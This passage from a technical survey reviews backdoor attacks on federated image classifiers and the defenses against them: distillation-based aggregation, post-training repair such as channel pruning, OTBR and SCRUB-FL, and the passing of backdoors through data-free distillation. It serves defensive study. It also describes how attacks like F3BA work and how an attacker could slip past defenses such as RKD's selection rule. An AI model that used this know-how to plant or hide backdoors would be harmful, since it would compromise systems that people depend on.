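The constant *C* depends on the server's model and the image but not on the predictions. Plain parameter averaging has no such limit, so one client can set the global model to any value.

In the earlier example, the server could turn the logits into probabilities before averaging them. Each honest model then gives "dog" 99.3%, and each backdoored model gives "bird" almost 100%. The average is 70% for "dog" and 30% for "bird", so "dog" wins, although it lost when the logits were averaged. The backdoored models gain almost nothing by raising their score from 12 to 1,200, because their probability for "bird" is already close to 100%.

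The limit protects clear images better than ambiguous ones. If the honest models give "dog" only 55% on a blurred photograph, one malicious client among ten can change the averaged prediction to "bird", at 50.5%.

Roux and colleagues tested FedDistill with 20 clients, nine of them malicious, on CINIC-10, another set of small photographs in ten classes. Accuracy was 80.2% without malicious clients and 76.9% when the malicious clients all agreed on a random label for each image. Plain parameter averaging collapsed when only 10% of the clients sent random noise as parameters. When the malicious clients instead chose the most misleading class for each image, FedDistill's accuracy fell to 45.9%.

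The server can reduce this damage by combining the predictions more carefully. FedRAD takes the median of the clients' logits for each class and then converts the medians to probabilities. Taking the median of the probabilities directly may give results that don't add up to one. For example, if three clients each put 100% on a different class, every median is zero. Roux and colleagues propose ExpGuard, which keeps a running record of how unusual each client's predictions have been and lowers the weight of repeat outliers. ExpGuard brought accuracy on CINIC-10 back to 79.2% against the same attack. It worked less well when the malicious clients sent only predictions that an honest client might have sent, reaching 46.4% accuracy on CIFAR-100, against 66.8% with no attack.

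All of these attacks aim to lower accuracy, and the experiments used data spread evenly across clients and public images from the same distribution as the private ones. They do not measure whether a triggered backdoor reaches the server's model. However, the server never receives the malicious clients' parameters, so its model cannot inherit a backdoor through averaging. A malicious client can plant one only through its predictions on the public images, which the server can compare with those of other clients.

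The server needs only the average of the clients' predictions, so it could in principle collect them under secure aggregation. But it could then no longer check that each client had sent valid probabilities, so the √2 limit would no longer apply. ExpGuard could not run either, because it needs each client's predictions.

### Testing FedDF and FedRAD against backdoors

Fang and Chen tested the two methods on actual backdoors. They simulated 20 clients, four malicious, at α = 1, with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 and a 4-by-4 trigger on Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes. They used two existing attacks, the split trigger and Neurotoxin, and a new one called F3BA. In F3BA, the malicious clients change about 1% or less of the parameters, choosing those that matter least to the ordinary task, and adjust the trigger to suit the model.

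On CIFAR-10, all three attacks succeeded against both FedDF and FedRAD. On Tiny ImageNet, F3BA still succeeded, but the backdoors from the split trigger and Neurotoxin faded as training went on. The fading is weak evidence that distillation works, because in the same setup the split trigger also failed on Tiny ImageNet against plain averaging. Fang and Chen conclude that defenses of this kind do not fully erase the backdoor.

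The server's unlabeled images came from the same training sets as the clients' images, so a poor choice of unlabeled data does not explain the failure. However, the setup did not favor distillation, because clients trained for only two passes per round. Lin and colleagues found that FedDF clearly beats plain averaging only after about 40 passes of local training. Longer training makes the teachers more varied, which improves their average, but it would also give malicious clients more time to establish a backdoor.

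Fang and Chen recommend two other defenses for operators who can accept lower accuracy. Bulyan discards unusual updates and trims extreme parameter values, but it requires knowing how many clients are malicious. CRFL limits the size of the global model's parameters and adds noise to them. The noise that stopped F3BA in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy by nearly half.

### RKD: choosing the teachers first

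If backdoored models get into both the starting point and the group of teachers, the server can try to remove them before distilling. Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, built a defense called RKD on this idea. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between each local model's parameters and those of the current global model, which gives one number per client.
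2. It groups these numbers with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, and keeps the group with the highest average similarity.
3. Within that group, it takes the median of each parameter and drops the models that lie unusually far from the result.
4. It averages the remaining models to get the student, then distills from the same models using the mean of their logits.
5. It averages the student's parameters over the course of the distillation, which steadies the result, and sends this average out as the new global model.

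Only clients in the kept group receive the new model. The others continue with their old one, as in SD-CSFL.

Alharbi and colleagues simulated 30 clients on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and clothing. They made 20%, 40% or 60% of the clients malicious and put triggers in half of each malicious client's data. They tested five attacks, including F3BA and one designed to survive distillation. They report that RKD kept accuracy above 80% and the attack success rate (ASR) below 17%, and did better than FedDF, FedRAD and five other methods. At α = 0.1, some of the competing methods also had a low ASR, but only because their models had collapsed.

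Removing parts of RKD shows what each one contributes.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Distillation only, no selection of teachers | Reasonable with 20% malicious clients; much weaker at 40%; severe failure against F3BA at 60% |
| Clustering and distillation, no median step | Good at 20%; noticeably worse at 40%; higher ASR and lower accuracy at 60% |
| Both selection steps, no distillation | Low ASR, but accuracy about 20% lower than full RKD |

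The selection steps keep the backdoor out, and distillation restores the accuracy that the server loses by discarding clients. This agrees with the argument that distillation alone could not clean a student that starts from backdoored models.

RKD selects the client models most similar to the current global model, so, like FilterFL, it needs that model to be clean. An attacker who knows this selection rule could keep its model's parameters close to the global model's, and none of the five attacks was designed against the rule.

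HDBSCAN also needs a minimum group size. Alharbi and colleagues found that a fixed minimum of two led to a high ASR, while a fixed minimum of 20 excluded many honest clients. They instead lower the minimum by one each round, from a fifth of the clients down to two. With 30 clients, it starts at six and reaches two in the fifth round. This schedule worked even though it differs from the fixed minimum of two only in the first four rounds, which suggests that a backdoor that gets in early is hard to remove later.

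RKD's server also had better data than many real servers would. Its unlabeled images were 16% of the original training data (8,000 images for CIFAR-10), held out from the clients, so they came from the same source as the clients' data. An operator who can collect such images could probably label a few hundred to make a clean validation set.

RKD's running time compares well with that of other distillation methods. Alharbi and colleagues measured 42 seconds for RKD and 142 seconds for FedDF. FLAME, a defense that clusters the updates and adds noise to the average, took 37 seconds.

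### CLIP-Fed: a teacher from outside

The server can also distill from a model that the clients did not train. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Gai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model that OpenAI trained to match images with written descriptions. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by checking which class name fits it best. The paper's defense, CLIP-Fed, needs no images from clients because a generative model produces the server's images from prompts such as "a frog partially obscured by leaves", and each prompt supplies the image's label.

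The server first clusters the local models by their parameters and keeps a group that contains at least half of the clients, which assumes that most clients are honest. It averages this group and then retrains the average in two ways. It pulls the model's internal features for each class toward CLIP's features for the same class, and it distills CLIP's answers into the model. The loss for the second part is

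$$L = \ell\big(y,\, f(x)\big) + \mu\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x)\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(f(x)\big)\Big)$$

where *f* is the global model, *y* is the label from the prompt and μ sets the weight of CLIP's answers.

Gai and colleagues also try to deal with the missing trigger. They add visible patches to some images and measure which frequencies the patches change most. They then add random noise at those frequencies to the server's images and keep the correct labels, so that the model learns to ignore trigger-like disturbances during training. This resembles the last step of Neural Cleanse, but with a generic disturbance instead of a recovered trigger.

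They simulated 100 clients with uneven data. Each cell of the table gives clean accuracy followed by the ASR.

| Dataset and attack | Plain averaging | FLTrust | FLAME | CLIP-Fed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pixel patch | 78.9% / 96.1% | 73.5% / 84.8% | 70.8% / 3.6% | 81.5% / 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, split trigger | 78.2% / 91.7% | 76.2% / 46.7% | 72.8% / 4.2% | 81.8% / 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100, pixel patch | 43.1% / 97.1% | 36.1% / 48.5% | 45.1% / 38.0% | 45.5% / 0.4% |
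| CIFAR-100, split trigger | 46.0% / 93.7% | 41.4% / 56.9% | 45.2% / 0.6% | 46.2% / 0.4% |

CLIP-Fed beat FLTrust, which uses a clean validation set, by a wide margin. Here too, FLTrust did far worse than in its original tests. FedCPA, which compares the clients' most important parameters and needs no data, came close to CLIP-Fed on CIFAR-100, with 47.7% accuracy and an ASR of 1.2% against the pixel patch. But on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes are rare, FedCPA's ASR rose from 5.5% with 20% of the clients malicious to 90.2% with 30%, while CLIP-Fed's stayed below 5% even with 40%.

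In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with the pixel patch, CLIP-Fed's ASR was 2.6%, compared with 6.3% without the feature step and 7.4% without distillation. Removing either step also lowered accuracy by about six points. Gai and colleagues did not test a version without the clustering filter, so their results do not show whether CLIP's guidance could clean a model that had averaged in every malicious client. That test would be useful because the retraining needs only the averaged model, so the server could do it even under secure aggregation.

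CLIP-Fed's performance also depends on the task. CIFAR images show animals and vehicles, which also appear in CLIP's training data, and three versions of CLIP of different sizes all gave over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A federation of hospitals that classifies rare tumors would get much less from either the generated images or CLIP's outputs. CLIP's errors could then pull the global model away from what it learned from the clients. The operator also has to trust that nobody planted a backdoor in CLIP.

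### Choosing the unlabeled images

Distillation works with images from outside the task because a teacher's logits include a score for every class, not only the winning one. A CIFAR-10 model has no class for leopards, but given a photograph of one, it might output 4 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "truck". The student learns from these scores that spotted fur and a long tail count toward "cat" and against "truck". The student learns much less from an image that resembles nothing in the task.

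Lin and colleagues varied the unlabeled data to see how closely it must match the private data. On CIFAR, other sets of natural photographs and images from BigGAN, a public pretrained image generator, worked about equally well. Random noise caused an abrupt drop in accuracy. For accuracy on everyday photographs, the match between public and private data can therefore be looser than Bagdasaryan and colleagues expected.

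The number of classes in the unlabeled data matters less. For a CIFAR-100 task, Lin and colleagues used unlabeled images from ImageNet and removed every class that overlapped with the task. The variety of the remaining classes made little difference overall, though results were best when the unlabeled data had about as many classes as the task. The student fell further behind its teachers when the task was much broader than the unlabeled data. The gap was negligible on CIFAR-10 but about 6% when the task was ImageNet and the unlabeled images came from STL-10.

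The server does not need many images. In the CIFAR-100 test, 1% of the unlabeled data, about half as many images as one client held, still gave reasonably good results.

Finding suitable images can still be difficult. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Ensemble Distillation for Robust Model Fusion in Federated Learning* (2020) called the need for an unlabeled dataset or a generator "a strong assumption in real-world use". Text is a harder case than photographs. For their two text tasks, Lin and colleagues gave the server half of the original training data without labels, so those results do not show how well distillation works with text from other sources.

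The backdoor tests in FedRAD, RKD, and Fang and Chen's paper all used unlabeled images from the task's own dataset, and CLIP-Fed's used images generated to match its classes. None measured the ASR with unlabeled images from a different task, although Jia and colleagues did this for FedGame with street signs. A mismatch could weaken the defense in two ways. If the teachers disagree about unfamiliar images, it is harder for a median to separate malicious clients from honest ones, as FedRAD's noise variant showed. The student may also learn little from the images and stay close to its starting point, which may contain the backdoor.

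## Repairing the finished global model

Sometimes an operator learns of a backdoor only after training has ended. By then the server may have discarded the local models that screening and FilterFL need. Retraining without the malicious clients would be the surest remedy, but it is often impractical. Romandini, Mora and colleagues point out in their survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) that earlier clients may have left and that retraining takes time, computation and energy. The survey covers other ways to remove a client's influence from a trained model. Further training with the remaining clients is no substitute, because in their experiments a global model still did better on the data of clients who had left, and this advantage faded very slowly.

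The server can still change the global model's parameters directly. Its options depend on whether it has only the model or also has stored updates, unlabeled images or generators that clients trained. Researchers developed many of these repairs for customers who get a model from an untrusted supplier, and tested them on models that a single party had trained on partly poisoned data.

### Channel Lipschitz pruning: using only the weights

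A trigger has to change the model's answer by altering a small part of the image, so something inside the network must react strongly to a small change. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, look for these sensitive parts without running the model on any input. They give a score to each channel, a unit of a convolutional layer that scans the image for one pattern. The score is based on the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. For channel *k* in layer *l*, they use the upper bound

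$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \;\le\; \sigma\big(W_k^{(l)}\big)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function that turns an image into the channel's output, and $W_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights, arranged as a matrix. The spectral norm σ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The product over the earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so the server only has to compare the values of $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$. It removes every channel whose score exceeds

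$$\mu^{(l)} + u \cdot s^{(l)}$$

where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in that layer and the operator chooses *u*.

Suppose a layer has eight channels with scores 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 4.0. The mean is 1.375 and the standard deviation is about 1.0. With *u* = 2, the cutoff is about 3.4, and the server removes the last channel. With *u* = 3, the cutoff is about 4.4, and the channel stays, although its score is more than three times any other. Raising that channel's score would not change this, because the cutoff would rise too. FedNIA's threshold has the same weakness. At *u* = 3, the rule can never remove 10% or more of a layer's channels. ResNet-18, the image classifier in most of these tests, has at least 64 channels in each layer, so the server can remove at most six from its narrowest layers.

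Zheng and colleagues tested whether the score identifies backdoor channels by planting a pixel-patch backdoor in a ResNet-18 and measuring how much each channel's output changed when they added the trigger. The channels that changed most usually had the highest scores. A defender without the trigger cannot make this comparison but can compute the scores from the weights.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 98.7% to 2.8% and average clean accuracy from 94.0% to 93.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, it reduced the ASR from 97.5% to 1.9% and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 clean CIFAR-10 images left an average ASR of 36%. The pruning took less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

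The operator must choose *u* without being able to measure the ASR. Zheng and colleagues used 3 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Tiny ImageNet. As they lowered *u*, the ASR usually collapsed before accuracy began to fall, which leaves a range of safe values. That range depends on the network. Values between 3 and 4 worked well on most networks, but VGG-16 did best at about 9, which failed on the others.

Later tests of channel Lipschitz pruning gave worse results than the original paper. In *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran it on 16 combinations of attack and dataset. They counted a repair as successful if the attack success rate (ASR) fell below 20% and accuracy dropped by less than ten points, and only two repairs succeeded. The average ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 75%. In *Clean and Compact*, Phan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) found that the method removed backdoors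 but lowered accuracy by more than four points on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 51% on CIFAR-100. The three papers trained their networks differently, and a cutoff that suits one model may be wrong for another. An operator who applies the default cutoff to a new model cannot tell in advance which of these results to expect.

### Weakening components and restoring accuracy

Phan and colleagues weaken the suspicious parts of the network instead of deleting them. Their method splits each convolutional layer's weights into components, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The network's last layers responded much more strongly to inputs with a trigger than to clean images, and the researchers traced the difference to components with unusually large singular values. The server scales these components down. It can also drop the weakest components, which makes the model smaller.

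Scaling down costs some accuracy, so the server then fine-tunes the model on images that it synthesizes from the model itself. It adjusts 5,120 synthetic images until they produce the same internal statistics that the network recorded during its original training. The teacher is the backdoored model, because it has the highest clean accuracy, so the loss has to keep the backdoor from returning:

$$L = \big\|f_{bd}(x) - f(x)\big\|^2 - \gamma\,\big\|f_{bd}(x+\delta) - f(x+\delta)\big\|^2$$

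The repaired model *f* learns to agree with the backdoored model $f_{bd}$ on ordinary synthetic images *x* and to disagree with it on images with a small perturbation δ. The server chooses δ to make *f* err. The perturbed images stand in for triggered ones because the backdoored model assigns many of them to the target class.

On CIFAR-10, the method reduced the ASR from 99.4% to 2.2%, averaged over six attacks, and accuracy from 93.7% to 91.8%. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the ASR from 79.3% to 3.6% and accuracy from 70.1% to 67.1%. Both steps are necessary. Against a pixel patch on CIFAR-10, scaling down alone left an ASR of 14.3%, and fine-tuning alone left 96.7%. The model still reached 90.8% accuracy with an ASR of 0.7% when it was cut to a quarter of its original size. When Phan and colleagues used channel Lipschitz pruning to halve the model, accuracy dropped to 10%, which is no better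 than guessing. The ASR after the repair also stayed below 5% against an attacker who knew the defense and applied the scaling step during its own training.

OTBR, the method that Lin, Liu and colleagues propose, uses random noise as its substitute data. The server works as follows:

1. It gives the backdoored model random noise with random labels and trains it in reverse, so that its loss increases.
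2. It measures how much each neuron's weights changed. Neurons that change a lot on noise also tend to change a lot when a defender unlearns the real triggered images.
3. It removes the neurons that changed most from the original model.
4. It matches up the neurons of the pruned and the backdoored model and takes a weighted average of the two.

Pruning alone can ruin the model's accuracy. Against a trigger that differs from image to image, it reduced the ASR on CIFAR-10 from 97.9% to almost zero, but it also reduced accuracy from 92.9% to 40.6%. The last step raised accuracy to 85.3% and the ASR to 9.5%. Matching the neurons before averaging the two models is essential. With a pixel patch as the trigger, the ASR after averaging was 81.1% without matching and 1.1% with it. OTBR succeeded in all 16 cases, with an average accuracy loss of three points, while channel Lipschitz pruning succeeded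 in two.

These results come from single models, and averaging many clients' models may spread a backdoor differently over the weights. Two recent methods are designed for federated learning. *FedBNS* (Sui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes suppressing backdoor neurons without data. *DSBP* trains a student model to reproduce the combined answers of several teacher models on reconstructed clean images while ignoring synthetic triggered ones. It reports that the average attack success rate fell from 96.6% to 2.3% within 300 rounds, across three datasets and three types of backdoor. *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) proposes having clients vote on which neurons to prune, though malicious clients vote too.

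### Subtracting a known attacker's updates

A server that kept every client's updates can try to take one client's contribution back out. Wu, Zhu and Mitra (2022), in *Federated Unlearning with Knowledge Distillation*, developed this approach, and a later version, *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, applies it to backdoors. If *M* clients take part in each round with equal weight, the final model is the starting model plus the average update of every round:

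$$w_T = w_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k}\Delta_t^k$$

The server removes attacker *a* by subtracting its share:

$$w' = w_T - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t^a$$

Subtracting the attacker's updates gives a different model from one trained without the attacker, because the honest clients trained on global models that the attacker had already changed. Suppose a model has a single parameter, which starts at 0 and has a best value of 1, and each honest client moves it halfway to 1. In the first round, nine honest clients each send +0.5 and the attacker sends +5.5, so the average is +1.0 and the parameter reaches 1.0. In the second round the attacker is absent, and the honest clients send 0 because the parameter is already at its best value. Subtracting the attacker's share of 0.55 leaves 0.45. Without the attacker, the parameter would have reached 0.5 after the first round and 0.75 after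 the second. The subtraction removes the attacker's update but doesn't restore the second update that the honest clients would otherwise have sent. Over hundreds of rounds, such gaps can add up to a model that performs poorly.

Wu and colleagues use distillation to recover the accuracy lost in subtraction. The student is the model left after subtraction, and the server trains it on unlabeled images with the old global model, backdoor included, as the teacher. Distillation has more to correct here than in FedDF because subtraction has damaged the student. If subtraction removed the backdoor, training on ordinary images should not bring it back.

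Wehbi and colleagues, who developed SCRUB-FL, object that the procedure requires the server to already know which clients were malicious. Many servers lack this information. *FedTrident* (2026), a defense for models that classify road conditions, first identifies and excludes a malicious client, then subtracts its past updates. If the server identifies the wrong client, subtraction removes an honest client's contributions and leaves the backdoor in place.

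The server also needs each client's individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. *FedQUIT* (2024) criticizes this kind of method for requiring a stored history of every client's updates. A ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million parameters, so each update takes about 45 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, and 2,000 rounds with ten clients each would produce about 900 gigabytes. Storing individual updates also prolongs the privacy risk they carry.

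### Distilling into a partly erased copy

A server with only the global model and some unlabeled images can distill the model into a modified copy of itself. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, replace some of the copy's weights with random values before distilling. This breaks the connection between the trigger and the target class, and the copy relearns the ordinary task from the original model's outputs. Without the random values, the copy would already match the original and keep the backdoor.

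The server erases about a fifth of the weights overall, with the share rising from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the last convolutional blocks, then falling to 10% in the final classification layer. Early layers detect general features such as edges, and a student that loses them cannot easily relearn them from the teacher's outputs. When Pang and colleagues reversed the pattern and erased more of the early layers than the later ones, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.3% instead of 91.6%.

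The experiments tested six attacks with different sources of unlabeled images. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The street signs and both ImageNet sets come from outside the task, and the broader ImageNet sample covers 1,000 classes.

| Unlabeled images | Clean accuracy | Average ASR | Highest ASR of the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before repair) | 92.7% | 97.2% | 100% |
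| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Street signs | 82.6% | 18.0% | 83.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 91.1% | 15.3% | 61.8% |
| Broader ImageNet sample | 92.0% | 9.7% | 22.6% |

With unlabeled images from the task itself, the method did better than some procedures that use labels. Fine-Pruning used the same number of CIFAR-10 images (2,500) with correct labels and left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 22.6%. On a traffic-sign classifier, the method reduced the ASR from 97.5% to 0.5% using unlabeled images of signs, while Fine-Pruning left it at 51.8%.

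Images from other tasks worked less reliably. Street signs worked almost as well as real task images in FedGame's trigger search, but using them for distillation lowered accuracy by ten points and left one backdoor nearly intact. The student has to learn the whole task from the teacher's outputs on these images, whereas a trigger search only needs images that the trigger can push into the target class.

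When Pang and colleagues spread a fixed total of 2,000 outside images over more classes, accuracy hardly changed, but the ASR tended to fall. The teacher's full list of class probabilities also helped more than its top answer alone. On Tiny ImageNet, training on only the top answer lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 88.8%, probably because many of those photographs belong to no CIFAR-10 class.

This repair needs only the global model, so it works with secure aggregation. Unlike CLIP-Fed, it uses the backdoored model as the teacher and needs no other source of knowledge.

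### SCRUB-FL: generators that learn what looks suspicious

The methods above have no examples of the trigger. Some clients do have them, since malicious clients train on triggered images. Wehbi and colleagues designed SCRUB-FL to capture the trigger during training, without any client sending its data, and to use it after training ends. In each round, every client does the following:

1. It trains its local model as usual.
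2. It tests its own examples for signs of poisoning, one class at a time. One test finds the direction in which the network's internal features vary most and flags examples that lie far out along it, because poisoned images share the trigger and tend to line up. The other test splits the examples into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group.
3. It trains a small generator on all the flagged examples.
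4. It uploads the generator's parameters along with its local model.

The server averages the generators into one and stores it. After the last round, it generates 1,000 suspicious images and retrains the global model *f* with the loss

$$L = \frac{\lambda_u}{|X_g|}\sum_{x \in X_g} H\big(f(x),\, \mathbf{u}\big) + \frac{1}{|X_{ref}|}\sum_{(x,y) \in X_{ref}} H\big(f(x),\, y\big)$$

*H* is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the target. For the generated images $X_g$, the target **u** gives every class the same probability, so the model learns not to favor any class on them. For a set of clean labeled images $X_{ref}$, the target is the correct label *y*. The factor $\lambda_u$, set to 3, keeps the clean images from outweighing the unlearning.

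Suppose a ten-class model assigns a generated image to "bird" with 91% probability and gives each of the other classes 1%. Its cross-entropy against the uniform target is 4.15, and the lowest possible value is 2.30, reached when every class gets 10%. Training therefore weakens whatever makes the model so sure of "bird", but it doesn't teach the model what the image shows. Neural Cleanse instead retrains the model on patched images with their correct labels. A low ASR for SCRUB-FL means that the model no longer assigns triggered images to the target class, but it may still classify them wrongly.

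Wehbi and colleagues simulated 100 clients with α = 0.5 and selected 20 per round. They made 20%, 30% or 40% of the clients malicious. The attacks used a single patch, several patches with different target classes, or several patches that had to appear together. The table gives averages over all nine combinations of malicious share and attack type.

| Defense | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
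|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.1% | 81.7% | 96.2% |
| SCRUB-FL | 4.0% | 3.9% | 77.9% | 91.2% |
| Fine-Pruning | 8.7% | 9.8% | 72.7% | 42.4% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.7% | 8.6% | 67.0% | 37.3% |
| FLTrust | 68.4% | 54.8% | 65.2% | 70.9% |
| FLAME | 67.9% | 47.2% | 57.0% | 65.2% |

SCRUB-FL had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) and the best accuracy of the defenses on both datasets, though it lowered accuracy by about four points on CIFAR-10 and five on traffic signs. Its ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed near 4% as the share of malicious clients rose from 20% to 40%. FLTrust and FLAME, which act during training, left an ASR of at least 47% on both datasets. This supports the argument that filtering in each round cannot remove a backdoor that has already built up.

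The older repairs might do better with different settings. On traffic signs, Fine-Pruning had a low ASR here but ruined accuracy, while in Pang and colleagues' tests it kept accuracy at 99.7% but left a high ASR. Their models were not federated, but the contrast suggests that the results depend heavily on how many neurons a defender removes and how long the fine-tuning lasts.

Part of the accuracy loss under SCRUB-FL may come from honest clients. The grouping test always produces a smaller group, even in a class without poisoned examples, so honest clients train their generators on unusual but clean images. The model then learns to give uncertain predictions on some of those images too. Removing the feature test lowered accuracy further, from 78.3% to 63.0% on CIFAR-10 with several patches and 20% malicious clients, and raised the ASR from 5.0% to 8.0%.

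SCRUB-FL also depends on data that a federated server usually lacks. Wehbi and colleagues present it as a defense that works without clean data on the server, but $X_{ref}$ consists of 500 correctly labeled images from the test set, five times the size of FLTrust's root dataset. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, report effective repair with only 0.1% of the clean data, which would be 50 images for CIFAR-10. Drawing the 500 images from the test set probably did not inflate SCRUB-FL's accuracy figures much. Even if the model had memorized all of them and they had remained in the test, measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 would have risen by only about one point. A more serious problem is that Wehbi and colleagues did not test the 500 labeled images without the generated ones, so the experiments do not show how much the generators contribute.

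An operator could replace the labeled images with unlabeled ones and use the global model to label them, since it classifies ordinary images well. No published test of SCRUB-FL covers this change. The server's side of the method otherwise suits federated learning well, because the server needs only the averaged model and the averaged generator, and it could collect both under secure aggregation.

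Wehbi and colleagues also assume that malicious clients poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including the suspicion tests and the generator training. They argue that a client cannot see which of its examples the software flags. But an attacker who controls the device, as in the threat model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, also controls that software and can upload any generator. Honest clients hold no triggered images, so if the malicious clients do not cooperate, the averaged generator contains no information about the trigger. The retraining would then amount to fine-tuning on 500 clean images, with a penalty for confidence on unusual images.

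## When the substitute data carries or preserves the backdoor

Distillation and most repairs train the global model on substitute data, so the model can learn any flaws in that data. SCRUB-FL's server, for example, has to rely on generators that malicious clients helped to train. Screening and trigger search carry less of this risk because they run models on the inputs without changing any parameters. Poisoned inputs can distort a score but cannot directly plant a backdoor.

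### Images synthesized from a backdoored model

A server with no images can synthesize some from the model it wants to clean. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, measured how often a backdoor passes from a model to a student distilled from it. They trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers, each with a different backdoor, and distilled each one into a smaller student in four ways: with 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, with images synthesized by two optimization-based methods, and with patches cut from a single large photograph.

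Students trained on clean images had an average ASR of 5.5%. Each of the three methods that did not use the original data passed on three to eight of the ten backdoors with an ASR above 90%.

The synthesis methods fail because of how they choose images. They look for inputs on which the teacher *T* and the student *S* disagree most, since the student has the most to learn from those:

$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x)\,\big\|\,S(x)\big)\Big]$$

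Here *P* is the generator, or the set of images under optimization. Suppose that on an ordinary dog photograph the teacher gives "dog" 99% and the half-trained student gives it 90%, so the divergence is 0.07. On an image with the trigger, the teacher gives "bird" 99% while the student, which has no backdoor yet, gives "dog" 99%, so the divergence is 4.5. The search therefore favors images that contain something like the trigger, and the student then learns to copy the teacher's answer to them. FilterFL uses this tendency to find triggers.

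The photograph patches contained no trigger and were made without the teacher, but the student still learned a backdoor triggered by a watermark, with an ASR of 100%. Hong and colleagues conclude that the teacher's probabilities can transfer a backdoor even when no image contains the trigger. They suggest that the watermark resembles random noise, which the random changes to the patches during training may imitate.

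The students' clean accuracy does not reveal whether they inherited the backdoor. Using more realistic images does not prevent the transfer, since the method that produced the most realistic ones still passed on the watermark backdoor with an ASR of 99%.

Their remedy, Anti-Backdoor Data-Free KD, has two parts. The first, which they call a shuffling vaccine, filters the images during distillation. The server makes a copy $\tilde{T}$ of the teacher and scrambles the order of the channels in its last few layers. An ordinary prediction draws on many channels and usually breaks. A backdoor relies on a few strongly activated ones, so its prediction often survives. The server scores each image by

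$$s(x) = \log \mathrm{KL}\big(\tilde{T}(x)\,\big\|\,T(x)\big)$$

A low score is suspicious because it means that scrambling hardly changed the prediction. In one test, a triggered image scored lower than a clean one about 98% of the time. The server steers the synthesis away from low-scoring images. It cannot do this with photograph patches, so it gives low-scoring patches less weight.

Some random shuffles fail to expose the trigger, and the server has no triggered images to test them with. It therefore distills once without protection, keeps the synthesized images and scores them. If more than 2% score over three standard deviations below the mean, far more than a normal distribution would produce, the server accepts the shuffle. Otherwise it tries another, up to eight times. An operator can also take this many low scores as a sign that the synthesized data contains a trigger.

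The second part, self-retrospection, acts on the student late in training. The server searches for one perturbation δ that changes the student's predictions on as many images as possible, and trains the student's parameters θ to ignore it:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{KL}\big(S(x_i \mid \theta)\,\big\|\,S(x_i + \delta \mid \theta)\big)$$

The table shows results for one of the two synthesis methods. The last row averages all ten backdoors.

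| Trigger | ASR, clean images | ASR, synthesized images | ASR with the remedy | Clean accuracy, synthesized images | Clean accuracy with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid patch | 4.3% | 96.9% | 0.7% | 71.9% | 68.3% |
| Watermark | 11.1% | 93.9% | 22.5% | 82.7% | 78.2% |
| 3-by-3 square | 1.7% | 96.8% | 33.3% | 80.9% | 71.7% |
| Faint change to the whole image | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 70.7% |
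| Average of ten | 5.5% | 48.3% | 10.3% | 78.3% | 72.3% |

The remedy removes most of the damage but leaves one backdoor working on a third of triggered images. In the fourth row, the backdoor never reached the student, so the remedy lowered accuracy by 11 points without any benefit. An operator who cannot measure the ASR would not know that the remedy was unnecessary there.

The two parts of the remedy compensate for each other's weaknesses. On the watermark, a randomly chosen shuffle alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of 57.0%, self-retrospection alone left 44.1%, and both together left 22.5%. On the grid patch, the shuffle brought the ASR to 0.3%, while self-retrospection alone left 76.2%, because the grid patch was not the perturbation that affected the student most. With photograph patches as the data, the remedy cut the watermark's ASR from 100% to 21.8%, but clean accuracy dropped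 from 82.3% to 62.3%.

Hong and colleagues also decided when to add self-retrospection by checking clean accuracy, which a server without labeled data cannot measure. They distilled from one teacher at a time and left distillation from groups of teachers in federated learning to later work. A server under secure aggregation has only the finished global model to learn from, so it is in the single-teacher setting they tested.

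### Public images that mislead a clean teacher

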